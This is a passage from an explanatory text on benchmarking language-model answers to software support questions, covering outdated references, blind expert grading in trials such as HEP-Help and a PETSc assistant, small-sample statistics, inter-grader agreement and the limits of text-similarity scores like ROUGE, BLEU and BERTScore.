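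Outdated references tend to favor systems built from the archive that supplied them. A model that has learned from the project's old threads, or that retrieves them during the test, is more likely to give the outdated answer and match the reference. A general model with more recent training text may give the current answer and be marked wrong. This bias affects a comparison many projects want to make, between a system built from their archive and a general model.

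### New references for 991 repair questions

If archived replies are this uncertain, a project can keep the users' questions and have experts write new answers. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) did this with Reddit posts in *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions*. They ranked posts by how much discussion they drew and edited the chosen ones so that each made sense alone. This gave them 335 questions on phone repair, 306 on computer repair and 350 on data recovery.

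Three experts, one per field, wrote the reference answers. Each had more than ten years' experience. To save them time, the team showed them the five comments with the most upvotes under each post. The experts could reuse or combine these comments and were told to ignore any that were wrong. Three other experts then reviewed the answers and revised 31 of the 991 (3.1 percent), mostly to make the steps clearer.

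The small number of revisions is weaker evidence of consistency than the team takes it to be, because the reviewers read a finished answer and decided whether to change it. People let more pass that way than they would if they first wrote their own answer and then compared the two. The paper also doesn't report how often the top comments were wrong, although the team noticed that some Reddit advice was misleading or potentially unsafe. With that number, readers could judge how much worse a benchmark would be if it used the most popular reply instead.

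The team gave the questions to six models in English and in a Bangla translation. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded every answer from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked it as safe or unsafe. The grader was given the expert's answer only when grading correctness. The table shows the English results as averages over all questions, calculated from the paper's scores for each type of problem.

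| Model | Correctness (1–5), all questions | Safe answers, phones | Safe answers, computers | Safe answers, data recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 75% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 3.0 | 22% | 40% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.0 | 57% | 79% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 2.8 | 13% | 36% | 66% |
| Claude 4.6 | 2.7 | 18% | 47% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.4 | 47% | 76% | 76% |

Phone repair had the lowest safety scores for every model, and three of the six gave safe advice less than a quarter of the time. Phones have fragile connectors and batteries that can catch fire, and the answers often left out warnings about these. In data recovery, a typical mistake was to suggest running a disk repair program before copying the failing drive, which can destroy the remaining data. Llama was the least correct but safer than three stronger models, apparently because its advice was cautious and lacked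 detail. Most scores were lower in Bangla. DeepSeek's correctness on data recovery, for example, fell from 3.0 to 2.3.

GPT-5.4 came first on correctness and safety in all three fields, but the grader was a model from the same family. A grader may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, so GPT-5.4's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading can be biased and recommend adding human experts, but they did not have experts grade a sample. The safety scores depend entirely on the grader's judgment, because it had no expert answer to compare with.

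Correctness correlated only weakly with the other three scores, at 0.10 to 0.17 over 11,892 answers. Practicality and safety, which the judge scored without a reference, had a correlation of 0.63. This could mean that the expert answers help the judge catch mistakes it would otherwise miss, as intended. It could also mean that the judge took points off for valid repairs that the expert did not choose. Rahman and colleagues accept that a fault can have several proper repairs, yet each question has one reference.

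The instructions probably lowered the correctness scores too. The models had to answer in one concise paragraph, while the experts had to write detailed solutions with causes, tests, tools and warnings. A short, correct answer would lack some of the reference's points.

### Repairing the references

Few projects can pay six specialists to review a thousand questions, but a maintainer can check a small random sample to see whether the references have a problem. If 10 percent of the references are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain about five wrong ones, and the chance that it contains none is about half a percent. It is better if the maintainer answers each question before reading the archived reply, to avoid being influenced by it. This takes longer, but there are only 50 questions.

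If the check turns up a problem, what the tester does next affects the ranking. For models A and B from the example, the possible repairs give quite different results:

| What the tester does about the 10 outdated references | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 95% |
| Drops the 10 questions | 94% | 94% |
| Gives credit to right answers that contradict the reference | 95% | 95% |
| Corrects the references and regrades everything | 95% | 85% |

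Dropping disputed questions is the easiest fix, and it's fair to both models on the questions that remain. But here it produces a tie, because A was better only on questions where the archived answers were out of date. Disputes tend to arise where the software has changed or the experts disagree, which is often where users most need help. A project that drops disputed questions should report how many there were and publish them separately.

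Nearly two thirds of the obsolete answers that Zhang and colleagues checked still worked on an older version, so a tester can often keep an obsolete answer by adding a version label to the question. The model then has to answer for that version, which is also what a user who can't upgrade needs. It can be hard to tell which version a thread was about, because users often leave it out. The date of the post is only a rough guide, since many people run old releases. Labels also don't help with answers that never worked or no longer work anywhere.

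When a question has more than one valid solution, the tester can list several accepted references. For fujisan's question, the list would contain both settings that Jolivet named, and a model would get full credit for either. The tester should score an answer against the closest reference, since averaging over all of them would penalize a model for choosing one good solution. No list will be complete, however, and a model may offer a working method that nobody on the project has thought of.

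Graders need permission to overrule the reference when the model is right. This works only if they know the subject well enough to be sure and don't know which model wrote the answer. Otherwise they may reject a correct reference in favor of a fluent wrong answer. A project can reduce that risk by asking for evidence, such as a page in the current manual or a run of the suggested command.

Graders naturally recheck answers that lost points. If they only restore points, then in the table A recovers its 10, but B keeps the 10 it got for repeating outdated advice. When graders overrule a reference, they have to correct it and re-mark every model's answer to that question, including those that matched the old reference.

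## What happens when experts grade the answers by hand?

Experts who know the software can grade an answer without relying on the reference, by running the suggested command or reading the source code. They also notice errors the reference doesn't mention, such as a function that does not exist. But they may want a new assistant to succeed or fail, which can affect their grades, so in *blind grading* they score each answer without knowing who or what wrote it. Reading every answer takes a long time, so scientific software teams have run only small trials with hand grading.

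### HEP-Help

Particle physicists use many software packages, often with separate forums and chat channels, and newcomers may not know where to ask for help. In March 2024, Jim Pivarski of Princeton University started HEP-Help (HEP is short for high-energy physics) as a first place to ask. He described it in a conference talk, *HEP-Help* (Pivarski, 2024). A user posts a question on GitHub, and a bot replies within about a minute. At the time, the bot replied by rating and describing relevant documents. Pivarski also planned to recruit volunteers to take shifts correcting the bot. In the talk, he also reported testing whether fine-tuning ChatGPT on old answers would make it better at answering such questions itself.

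Pivarski collected questions from Stack Overflow and discarded the pairs with outdated answers, which left 85. Pivarski had written almost all the answers. Roughly 42 pairs went into fine-tuning, 21 into validation and 21 into the test. That is very little training data next to Purdue's 11,244 pairs, and Pivarski described the progress of the training as "not promising".

The fine-tuned model did pick up the style of the answers. Array libraries run fast when a program processes a whole array in one operation (vectorized code) and slowly when it loops over the elements one by one. Untuned ChatGPT always wrote loops, while the tuned model always tried to write vectorized code and usually got it wrong. In one example, a user of Awkward Array, a Python library for lists of different lengths, wanted to replace certain elements. The tuned model marked the elements to replace, then called ak.with_item,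 a function that does not exist, and made up its output. Someone who didn't know the library would have had little reason to doubt the answer before running it.

For the blind test, Pivarski wrote a tool that hid the author of each answer, then graded answers from the human experts, the untuned model and the tuned model from 0 to 10. Each answer took 5 to 10 minutes to grade, so grading all three answers to each of the 85 questions would take 21 to 43 hours. Pivarski did not specify which questions the test covered. Only the quarter set aside for testing would be fair to grade, because the tuned model was trained on the other answers. Grading that quarter would take about 5 to 11 hours.

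Pivarski presented the grades in a chart without giving the numbers, so other teams can't easily compare their results with his. The talk ended under the heading "Inconclusive conclusions". By then he thought that helping users was mostly a search problem, and that finding the right documents mattered more than how the model phrased its reply.

### Thirty-seven questions about PETSc

The PETSc assistant that Smith and colleagues tested in 2025 relies on this kind of search. They compiled 37 questions on Krylov methods, algorithms that solve large systems of equations by repeatedly improving a guess. KSPLSQR, the solver that fujisan needed, is one of them. GPT-4o answered the questions on its own, then with four passages retrieved from the PETSc documentation, and then with *reranking*. For reranking, the search program fetched eight passages, and a slower, more accurate program kept the four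 most relevant. When a question named a PETSc function, the system also added the manual page for it.

Reviewers gave each answer one score for correctness and completeness, without knowing which setup had produced it:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nonsense |
| 1 | Contains incorrect statements, including invented ones |
| 2 | Correct apart from minor inaccuracies |
| 3 | Clear and correct |
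| 4 | Ideal, close to an expert's reply |

Both forms of retrieval improved on GPT-4o alone:

| | Better than GPT-4o alone | Worse | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | 20 | 3 | 14 |
| With retrieval and reranking | 25 | 0 | 12 |

With reranking, 33 of the 37 answers scored 4 and the other four scored 3.

In January 2025, Smith and colleagues also tested a paid version of ChatGPT with a trick question about what KSPBurb does. PETSc has no KSPBurb, but the name follows the pattern of its solvers, and ChatGPT described it as a block version of an existing iterative method. The answer scored 0. With retrieval, the assistant replied that PETSc has no such function and that the name might be a typo. Later versions of ChatGPT also did better on this question without retrieval, so retrieval may not explain all of the improvement. An archive will contain few questions that test whether a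 model will report that something doesn't exist, but a project can easily add some.

The rubric leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgment. Invented statements belong under 1, but the KSPBurb answer got a 0. The answer that left out KSPLSQR got a 1, although the written reason was that it recommended more complicated methods, not that it contained a false statement. The rubric has no level for an answer that is accurate but unhelpful. Going from 1 to 3 also matters more than going from 3 to 4, because it turns a misleading answer into a correct one instead of polishing a correct one. A project would therefore learn more from the share of answers scoring 0 or 1 than from the average score.

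Smith and colleagues do not say that the 37 questions came from the mailing list, and they kept the list's archive out of the search index. They also mention no reference answers, so the reviewers relied on their own expertise. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the assistant would answer users' own questions, though it is a good example of how to grade. The team's scoring tool can also handle answers by PETSc developers, but the paper reports no scores for them, so we don't know how often a developer would have earned a 4.

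### How much can 37 questions show?

A different set of 37 questions would have given a somewhat different result. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. If many testers each drew a new set of questions at random and calculated an interval, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the system's true success rate. For small sets, a good formula is Wilson's:

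(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 33/37 = 0.892 and n = 37, the formula gives 0.855 ± 0.102, so the true share of ideal answers could be from about 75 to 96 percent. That is enough to say that the assistant usually answers such questions well, but not enough to tell whether it falls short on one question in four or one in twenty-five.

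Comparing two systems on the same questions takes fewer questions, because a hard question is hard for both. A *sign test* ignores the questions on which the scores were equal and counts how often each system did better. Retrieval changed 23 scores, 20 for the better and 3 for the worse. If retrieval made no real difference, each change would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

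2 × (1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771) / 2²³ = 1/2,048

The four numbers in brackets are the ways to get 0, 1, 2 or 3 tails in 23 tosses, so luck would produce such a result about once in 2,000 trials. For reranking, which improved 25 answers and worsened none, the chance is about 1 in 17 million. Even a small trial can therefore show clearly that retrieval helped on these questions.

It is less clear how much reranking adds to plain retrieval. It raised 11 scores, two of them by three points, but Smith and colleagues do not report whether it lowered any. Every final score was 3 or 4, so any answer that got worse must have dropped from 4 to 3. Only four answers ended at 3, so at most four got worse. If none did, the chance of such a result by luck is 1 in 1,024. If all four did, the chance is about 1 in 8, which is weak evidence that reranking helps.

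Total scores don't show which questions each system got right. Suppose system A answers 27 of 37 questions correctly and system B answers 33. If B got everything right that A did, it gained six questions and lost none, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance once in 32 trials. If B gained nine and lost three, the chance is about one in seven. Readers can check which case applies if the project publishes the score for each question.

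With HEP-Help's 21 test questions, the uncertainty is larger. A model that answered 11 of them well would have an interval of 32 to 72 percent. If two models were compared and there were no ties, one would have to win on at least 16 of the 21 questions to bring the chance of a lucky result below the customary 5 percent.

These calculations treat the questions as a random sample and the grades as correct. The PETSc questions cover one topic, and the team reported only the best of several combinations of language model and embedding program. If it used the same 37 questions to choose that combination, the reported scores partly reflect luck. The test may also have become too easy, because 33 answers already have the top score and a better system could raise the scores of only four.

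### What hand checks of ChatGPT found

The largest hand check of answers to archived programming questions tested the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave ChatGPT 517 Stack Overflow questions, chosen to cover popular and obscure topics, older and newer posts, and different kinds of question. They compared each answer, sentence by sentence, with the accepted answer, and consulted documentation and tutorials. The work took 216 person-hours, or about 25 minutes per answer, including time spent drawing up the error categories.

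Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52 percent of the answers. A single wrong term was enough to make an answer count as incorrect, so some of these answers may still have helped the user. In more than half of the wrong answers, the model had misunderstood the question. The error rate was 47 percent for questions from before ChatGPT's release and 58 percent for later ones, and it was also higher for rarely viewed questions than for popular ones. The researchers attribute both differences to how much the training data contained on each topic.

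The accepted answer alone would have been a poor standard for correctness. Kabir and colleagues found that 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers differed from it, although only 52 percent contained errors. Almost half of the correct answers to debugging questions used different logic or a different library. A grader who only compares the texts may reject such an answer, even though running both solutions would show that they work.

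The team also watched 12 programmers, 11 of them students, judge pairs of answers without being told which came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly. Participants could run code and consult documentation, but had only 20 minutes in total. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time, and 77 percent of those answers were wrong. They failed to notice a wrong answer 39 percent of the time. Many said that ChatGPT's thorough, easy-to-read explanations had convinced them.

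ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so picking its answers at random would have given a wrong one about 63 percent of the time. The 77 percent is no better than that, though the study is too small to say that it is worse. Preference is therefore a poor substitute for checking correctness, at least among people who don't know the subject well. The Max Planck Computing and Data Facility still used preferences for the last step of its help-desk trial. Staff picked simple, well-resolved tickets, a model screened the answers against the staff replies, and people then chose between the best systems. This saves a lot of reading, but it shows only which answer people liked better, and both may be wrong.

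Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, did a smaller hand check. They put 768 questions to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, and compared the answers with the accepted ones mainly by text similarity. A single researcher also rated answers to samples of 91 questions by hand and judged that about 44 percent had little in common with the accepted answer. When the two models did the rating, the figures were 22 percent for GPT-3.5 and 7 percent for Llama 2. The human ratings measure closeness to the accepted answer, which Kabir and colleagues had found to be different from correctness.

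Most studies of newer models have not had experts grade the answers by hand. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Large Language Model for Answer Generation*, Khan, Kanwal and colleagues (2026) gave 263 questions on quantum software to a medium-sized version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They scored its answers by similarity to the accepted ones and had a jury of three other models review those with low scores. They conclude that only 4 percent of the answers may contain invented or incorrect information. That figure isn't comparable to Kabir's 52 percent, because the jury would not have seen a wrong answer that resembled the accepted one. Rahman and colleagues' comparison of 2026 models on repair questions also used a model to grade the answers.

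When an answer is code, a test can run it. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) describes a benchmark that builds and runs each program with a real PETSc installation. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 wrote readable, well-structured code but did less well on correctness and on the library's conventions. Convincing presentation was therefore still a problem for graders well after GPT-3.5. However, most support questions ask for an explanation or a recommendation, which a test can't run.

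### Can graders tell who wrote an answer?

Pivarski's blind test had an unusual weakness because the grader had written almost all of the human answers. Pivarski reported no conscious memory of writing them, but people can recognize their own habits in work they don't remember. The untuned model always wrote loops, so anyone who noticed that pattern could also pick out its answers.

Kabir and colleagues gave both answers in their user study the same fonts and code formatting, but participants still identified ChatGPT's answer 81 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Ten of the 12 participants relied on the language and seven on the length. Five mentioned errors that they thought no person would make.

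Newer models may be harder to recognize. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 raters, mostly librarians and data managers, judged plans for handling research data written by people, a GPT model and a Llama model. Three raters recognized the GPT text as machine-written, 15 recognized the Llama text, and 7 mistook the human text for a machine's. So blind grading may hide that one model's answers are machine-written but not another's, which matters if graders are biased for or against machines.

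A tester can check whether the blinding worked by asking graders, after each grade, to guess who wrote the answer. If they guess no better than chance, it probably did. If they often guess right, the tester can check whether answers they took for a machine's got lower grades than equally correct ones they took for a person's. Removing greetings, signatures and phrases such as "as I wrote above" from the archived replies also helps.

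A grader who wrote the reference also brings their own taste. Someone who has spent years teaching users to avoid loops may mark down a loop that gives the right result. That may be fair in a library built for speed, but then the rubric should include speed so that the reader knows what the grade means. However, the author often knows the subject better than anyone else. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys et al., 2026), scientists judged a model's answers about papers they had written. One answer was about how a set of microphones was tested. The model developer who checked it noted only that it lacked detail, but the scientist saw that it left out the main test and got the order of events wrong.

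If a project has several maintainers, the simplest solution is for each to grade the questions that colleagues answered. Each grader then has most of the original answerer's expertise and is less likely to come across their own sentences. A project with only one maintainer could ask an experienced user to grade part of the set as a check.

### Grading the archived answer too

HEP-Help graded the human answers blind, as it did the models' answers. The human scores provide a baseline, so a model that averages 6 out of 10 has matched the maintainers if their own replies also average 6. Graders may also catch an outdated or incomplete reference, because they have less reason to defer to an answer when they don't know it is the official one.

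Human answers are rarely perfect. In Kabir and colleagues' user study, participants rated the correctness of Stack Overflow answers at 4.4 out of 5 on average and ChatGPT's at 3.2. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Delile and colleagues, which covered 270 Stack Overflow questions about privacy and found that 74 percent of accepted answers were correct, compared with 71 percent of ChatGPT's. If a benchmark had used those accepted answers as references, about a quarter of its references would have been wrong.

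Experts can prefer a model's answers to those of other experts. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), 16 American law professors wrote 40 questions for courses on contracts, answered them, and then compared anonymized answers from models and from each other in 2,918 pairs. The professors preferred the models' answers in 75 percent of the comparisons. They flagged 3.5 percent of the models' answers as harmful, against 12 percent of their colleagues'. Legal questions often have several defensible answers, so polish may count for more in law than it should in software support, where the advice either works or doesn't. Still, a test that assumes the human answer is the best possible one could never show that a model's answer was better.

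Archived replies are at a disadvantage in this kind of comparison. A maintainer wrote to one person, perhaps in a hurry, and could expect a follow-up question if something was unclear, while the model wrote a complete answer for a test. A short reply that solved the user's problem may therefore get a lower grade for completeness than a long one that nobody has tried. Grading correctness separately from completeness keeps this disadvantage from deciding the result.

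Including the archived answers also adds 37 answers to grade in a trial the size of PETSc's, or three to six hours of work at Pivarski's pace. That seems worth it for a first test of an archive. Once a project knows how good its archived answers are, it can leave them out of later rounds.

### When experts disagree

Smith and colleagues do not report how often their reviewers gave the same score, and Pivarski graded alone. The usual measure of agreement is *kappa*, which allows for the fact that graders will sometimes agree by chance:

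kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders mark 100 answers as right or wrong and agree on 90. If each marks half the answers right, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If each marks 90 answers right, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa falls to 0.44. When almost every answer is good, as in the PETSc trial with reranking, kappa can be low even though the graders rarely disagree, so it is best to also publish the percentage of answers they agree on.

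Kabir and colleagues found that agreement can be hard to reach. Two of the researchers independently labeled 20 answers and got a kappa of only 0.45, using a version of the measure for several graders. They discussed their disagreements, merged overlapping error categories and rewrote unclear definitions. On 20 new answers they reached 0.83, and then divided up the rest. Most of the 517 answers therefore had only one labeler, and the 52 percent depends on both people having learned to apply the same rules. A high kappa after such discussions shows that the graders are consistent, but they may have agreed on a mistaken rule.

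Checklists can help graders notice errors as well as agree with each other. Martin-Boyle and colleagues worked with three scientists on 68 questions and answers to draw up a list of 20 common errors in seven groups, then tried it with ten other scientists. The list appeared to help those ten notice invented details and faulty citations they had overlooked, but they still differed over which errors mattered most. A checklist for a software project might cover whether every function and option in the answer exists, which version the advice applies to, and whether following it could destroy data.

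A project also needs a rule for the disagreements that remain. In *How Close Is ChatGPT to Developer Judgment?*, Reis, Maia and Dantas (2025) had GPT-4.1 choose the most accurate of five existing answers to each of 776 Java questions. In 343 cases it chose an answer other than the accepted one, and two of the researchers rated these choices from 1 to 5. If their ratings differed by more than one point and at least one was above 3, they discussed the answer again. If they still disagreed, they averaged their ratings. Of the 343 choices, 235 were rated 4 or 5, so a grader who counted only the accepted answer as correct would have rejected many good ones. The ratings weren't blind, because the scale's wording named ChatGPT, which may have made the raters more or less generous.

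Averaging two graders' scores is reasonable when they differ by a point, but it can be misleading when they are far apart. If one PETSc reviewer gives an answer 4 and another gives it 1, the average of 2.5 would mean the answer is mostly correct with a few small slips, which neither reviewer thinks. More likely, one reviewer noticed an error that the other missed, such as an option that the last release removed. If checking the software or its manual doesn't settle the disagreement, the project can publish both scores and check whether its comparison of the models depends on which one it uses.

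## Can an answer be scored by how closely its text matches the expert's?

Grading answers by hand is slow, so many researchers use a program to compare the model's answer with the reference. The program produces a *text-similarity score*, usually between 0 and 1, with little effort. The best-known scores come from machine translation and summarization, where a good output tends to share many words with the reference. A support answer can be right in many more ways, but researchers still use these scores to test correctness. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses exact matching, word overlap, BLEU, ROUGE and embedding similarity alongside a language model as judge.

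### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts have in common:

precision = shared words / words in the model's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference

ROUGE-1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose the reference answer to a short version of fujisan's question is "use -ksp_type lsqr for a rectangular matrix", which is seven words if split at spaces.

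| Model's answer | Correct? | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| use -ksp_type gmres for a rectangular matrix | No | 6 | 0.86 |
| do not use -ksp_type lsqr for a rectangular matrix | No | 7 | 0.88 |
| use -ksp_type cgls for a rectangular matrix | Yes | 6 | 0.86 |
| KSPLSQR solves the least-squares problem | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The first answer would leave the user with another error, because GMRES is a PETSc solver that needs a square matrix. The second reverses the maintainer's advice but scores higher than the first. The third is acceptable but gets the same score as the first. According to PETSc's *KSPCGLS* manual page, CGLS accepts rectangular matrices, though LSQR is probably the better choice. The last answer names the right solver but scores zero, because the program treats "KSPLSQR" and "lsqr" as unrelated words, even though Jolivet used both names in one sentence of the original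 reply.

Length also affects the score. An entirely correct 60-word explanation that contained all seven words of the reference would have a recall of 1 but a precision of only 7/60, so it would score 0.21, far below the GMRES answer.

Related scores also account for word order. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and again gives the GMRES answer 0.86. *Edit similarity* depends on how many changes it takes to turn one text into the other.

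BLEU, the standard score in machine translation for many years, uses precision only. It takes the share of the answer's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference, and combines the four shares:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here b is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise. For the GMRES answer, the shares are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and BLEU is 0.49. The wrong word breaks up several of the longer runs, so it lowers BLEU more than it lowers ROUGE-1, but "cgls" would lower BLEU just as much. If a short answer shares no run of four words with the reference, its BLEU is 0 unless the program adds a small correction.

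### Comparing meaning instead of words

*Embedding similarity* should give a high score to a correct answer even if its wording differs from the expert's. A program turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, as the Purdue team did to find near-duplicate questions. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) explain how to get one list for a whole text by averaging the lists that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, produces for each word or piece of a word.

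The plain average works poorly. Its correlation with people's similarity ratings was 0.55 over seven sets of sentence pairs (1 would be perfect agreement). Reimers and Gurevych then trained the model on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the correlation rose to 0.75.

These ratings measure how related two sentences are, not whether either is true. An answer that recommends GMRES for a rectangular matrix is closely related to one that recommends LSQR. In a reply of several paragraphs, a single wrong option may hardly change the average. The scores may also be less reliable on specialist subjects. When the researchers tested a version of their model on arguments from online debates, the correlation was 0.74 on topics it had trained on and 0.51 on a new one.

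BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) proposed for translation and image captions, keeps a separate list of numbers for each word piece. It finds the most similar piece of the answer for each piece of the reference, and averages these similarities to get the recall. It then does the reverse for each piece of the answer to get the precision, and combines the two as ROUGE-1 does. In the paper's example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because it can match only the words themselves, whereas BERTScore can match "foreign" with "imported".

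Raw BERTScores are hard to read because almost any two English sentences get a high one. The researchers therefore calculated the average score b for a million random pairs and rescaled the results:

rescaled score = (raw score − b) / (1 − b)

If b is 0.82, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.17. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the models, but readers are less likely to mistake 0.85 for 85 percent correct.

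### Half a million GitHub issues

Hu and colleagues used BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and edit similarity to score ten models, all now old, on CodeRepoQA, their set of GitHub issues. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with an average of 0.183 over the four scores. GPT-4 got 0.164, just below CodeQwen, a much smaller open model, and GPT-4o came last with 0.138. Hu and colleagues concluded that language models were still limited in answering software questions and that larger models were not always better.

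The scores don't support the first conclusion. They show that the models' replies shared few words with the last maintainer reply, which may not answer the original question, as in the SciPy discussion about sparse arrays. The paper also gives no figure for how much two maintainers' replies to the same issue would overlap. If a second maintainer would also score about 0.18, the best model has matched the experts on this measure.

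The ranking is doubtful for a similar reason. With so many issues, luck can't explain much of the gap between GPT-4o and CodeQwen, but a difference in style could. A model that writes long, structured replies will score below one that writes two plain sentences, as maintainers often do. Hu and colleagues don't report the length of the models' answers, so readers can't check this.

They also divided the issues into five equal groups by question length and reported that the models did best on "medium-length" ones. But the middle group averaged 0.159, slightly less than the shortest group (0.161) and less than the second-shortest (0.170). It would be more accurate to say that scores fell a little as questions got longer, except among the shortest. Even that decline could come from the maintainers' replies rather than the models' ability, since a long discussion may end with a remark that no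 model could predict.

### Quantum software questions

Khan and colleagues used embedding similarity to score answers to their 263 questions about quantum software. They started with 2,832 records from four Stack Exchange forums, but only 1,147 had a usable accepted answer. They then dropped every question-answer pair with a link because their model ran offline. That removed 77 percent of these answers, probably including many that pointed to documentation.

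DeepSeek-R1 produced 260 usable answers, and their average similarity to the accepted answers was 0.64. The team treated a score above 0.5 as a sign that an answer was reliable, and so concluded that more than 86 percent were reliable. They give no evidence for that threshold. The paper mentions that human experts validated the output but reports no results from this check.

The jury of other models reviewed only the 36 answers that scored below 0.5 and judged two thirds of them correct but differently worded, which suggests that a low similarity score is a poor sign of error. But the team's prompt offered only two explanations for a low score, a wrong answer or a different style, and gave 88.9 percent as the expected share of style differences. That could have biased the verdicts toward "correct", although the jury still found more errors than that figure implied.

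The remaining third is 12 answers, or 4.6 percent of the 260, which the paper reports as 4 percent. If one in ten of the 224 answers the jury never saw was also wrong, the total would be about 34 wrong answers, or 13 percent. The results therefore show that the model usually wrote about the same things as the person whose answer the asker accepted, but not how often the model was right.

### Matching replies with the wrong questions

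Neither study shows what score an irrelevant answer would get. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RECOM*, using questions from AskReddit, a Reddit forum for open-ended questions such as whether money buys happiness. They had five small open models answer each question in under 50 words. They then removed questions that any model had refused to answer, which left 11,528, all newer than the models' training data.

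The researchers scored each answer against all the direct replies to the question. Then they shuffled the answers, so that each set of replies was paired with an answer the same model had written to a different question, and scored them again. Shuffling keeps the length and style of the answers the same but removes their connection to the question. A useful score should be much higher for the real pairs than for the shuffled ones. It should also differ between models if some are better than others.

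The team used Cohen's d to put both comparisons on one scale. It divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Score | Real pairs, five models | Random pairs | Largest gap between two models (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.286–0.292 | 0.047 | under 0.1 |
| BERTScore precision, raw | 0.848–0.867 | 0.835 | 0.63 |
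| ROUGE-L | 0.167–0.218 | 0.123 | 0.40 |
| BLEU, single words only | 0.211–0.226 | 0.166 | under 0.14 |

Embedding similarity easily separated real pairs from random ones, with a d of about 2, but gave the five models almost identical scores. BERTScore precision separated the models best but was only slightly higher for real pairs than for random ones. Krishnappa and colleagues call this the validity–discrimination tradeoff. They suggest that embedding models learn to place all texts on one topic close together, so five relevant answers to the same question look nearly the same, whatever their differences. They did not test this explanation directly.

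BERTScore's ranking of the models mostly reflected answer length. Qwen 2.5's answers averaged 12 words and Llama 3.1's averaged 33, and the ranking by precision was nearly the same as the order from shortest to longest. When the researchers used a regression to remove the effect of word count, the largest gap fell from 0.63 to 0.09. MoverScore, which also compares word embeddings, kept most of its smaller gap (0.37 before the correction and 0.34 after) but was only modestly good at recognizing real pairs.

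The models may have been about equally good. All were of similar size, the team had no independent ranking of them, and three language models used as judges could hardly tell them apart either. The questions also have no correct answers, so the trade-off may be weaker in technical support, where one model can be clearly right and another wrong.

The shuffling test would work on any archive, and a project could run it in an afternoon. Random pairs from a PETSc list would probably score higher than those from Reddit, because nearly every message mentions matrices, solvers and options. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, since the GMRES answer would pass it easily. A harder version would pair each reference with the answer to the most similar other question in the archive, for instance one about a square matrix. If these pairs score as high as pairs of answers to the same question,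 the score measures little besides topic.

### Agreement with human graders

Correlations between these scores and human judgments vary widely from one task to another:

| Study | Texts | Correlation with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| *CUS-QA* (2025) | Answers to questions about local knowledge | Above 0.85 for BLEU and ROUGE-L |
| *BenGER* (2026) | 45 solutions to German law problems | 0.70 for BLEU, 0.68 for ROUGE |
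| *Beyond Text Matching* (2026) | Explanations of compiled programs | 0.42 for ROUGE-L, 0.36 for BERTScore |
| *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) | Answers to legal questions | 0.05 to 0.23 for BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore |

The first figure is high partly because the answers in *CUS-QA* are mostly names, which a model can hardly paraphrase. The figure is also based on comparing systems' average scores, in which errors on individual answers can cancel out. A score may therefore rank systems well but be unreliable for any one answer. The two legal studies reach opposite results, possibly because graders judged the overall quality of a solution in one and the relevance of an answer in the other.

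None of these tests used a project's archive. Support answers contain exact option names, much like the exact names in *CUS-QA*, but the explanations around them can take many forms. The only way to know whether text-matching scores work for a given archive is to have an expert grade perhaps 50 answers and check whether the scores rank them in roughly the same order as the expert's grades.

### Where the scores are useful

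Matching works best where the wording can't vary. If the solution is a particular command, the tester can list the accepted forms, here "lsqr", "KSPLSQR" and perhaps "cgls", and have a program search for them. An answer that contains none of them is probably wrong, so a grader can check those answers first. An answer that contains one may still be wrong, like the answer beginning "do not use".

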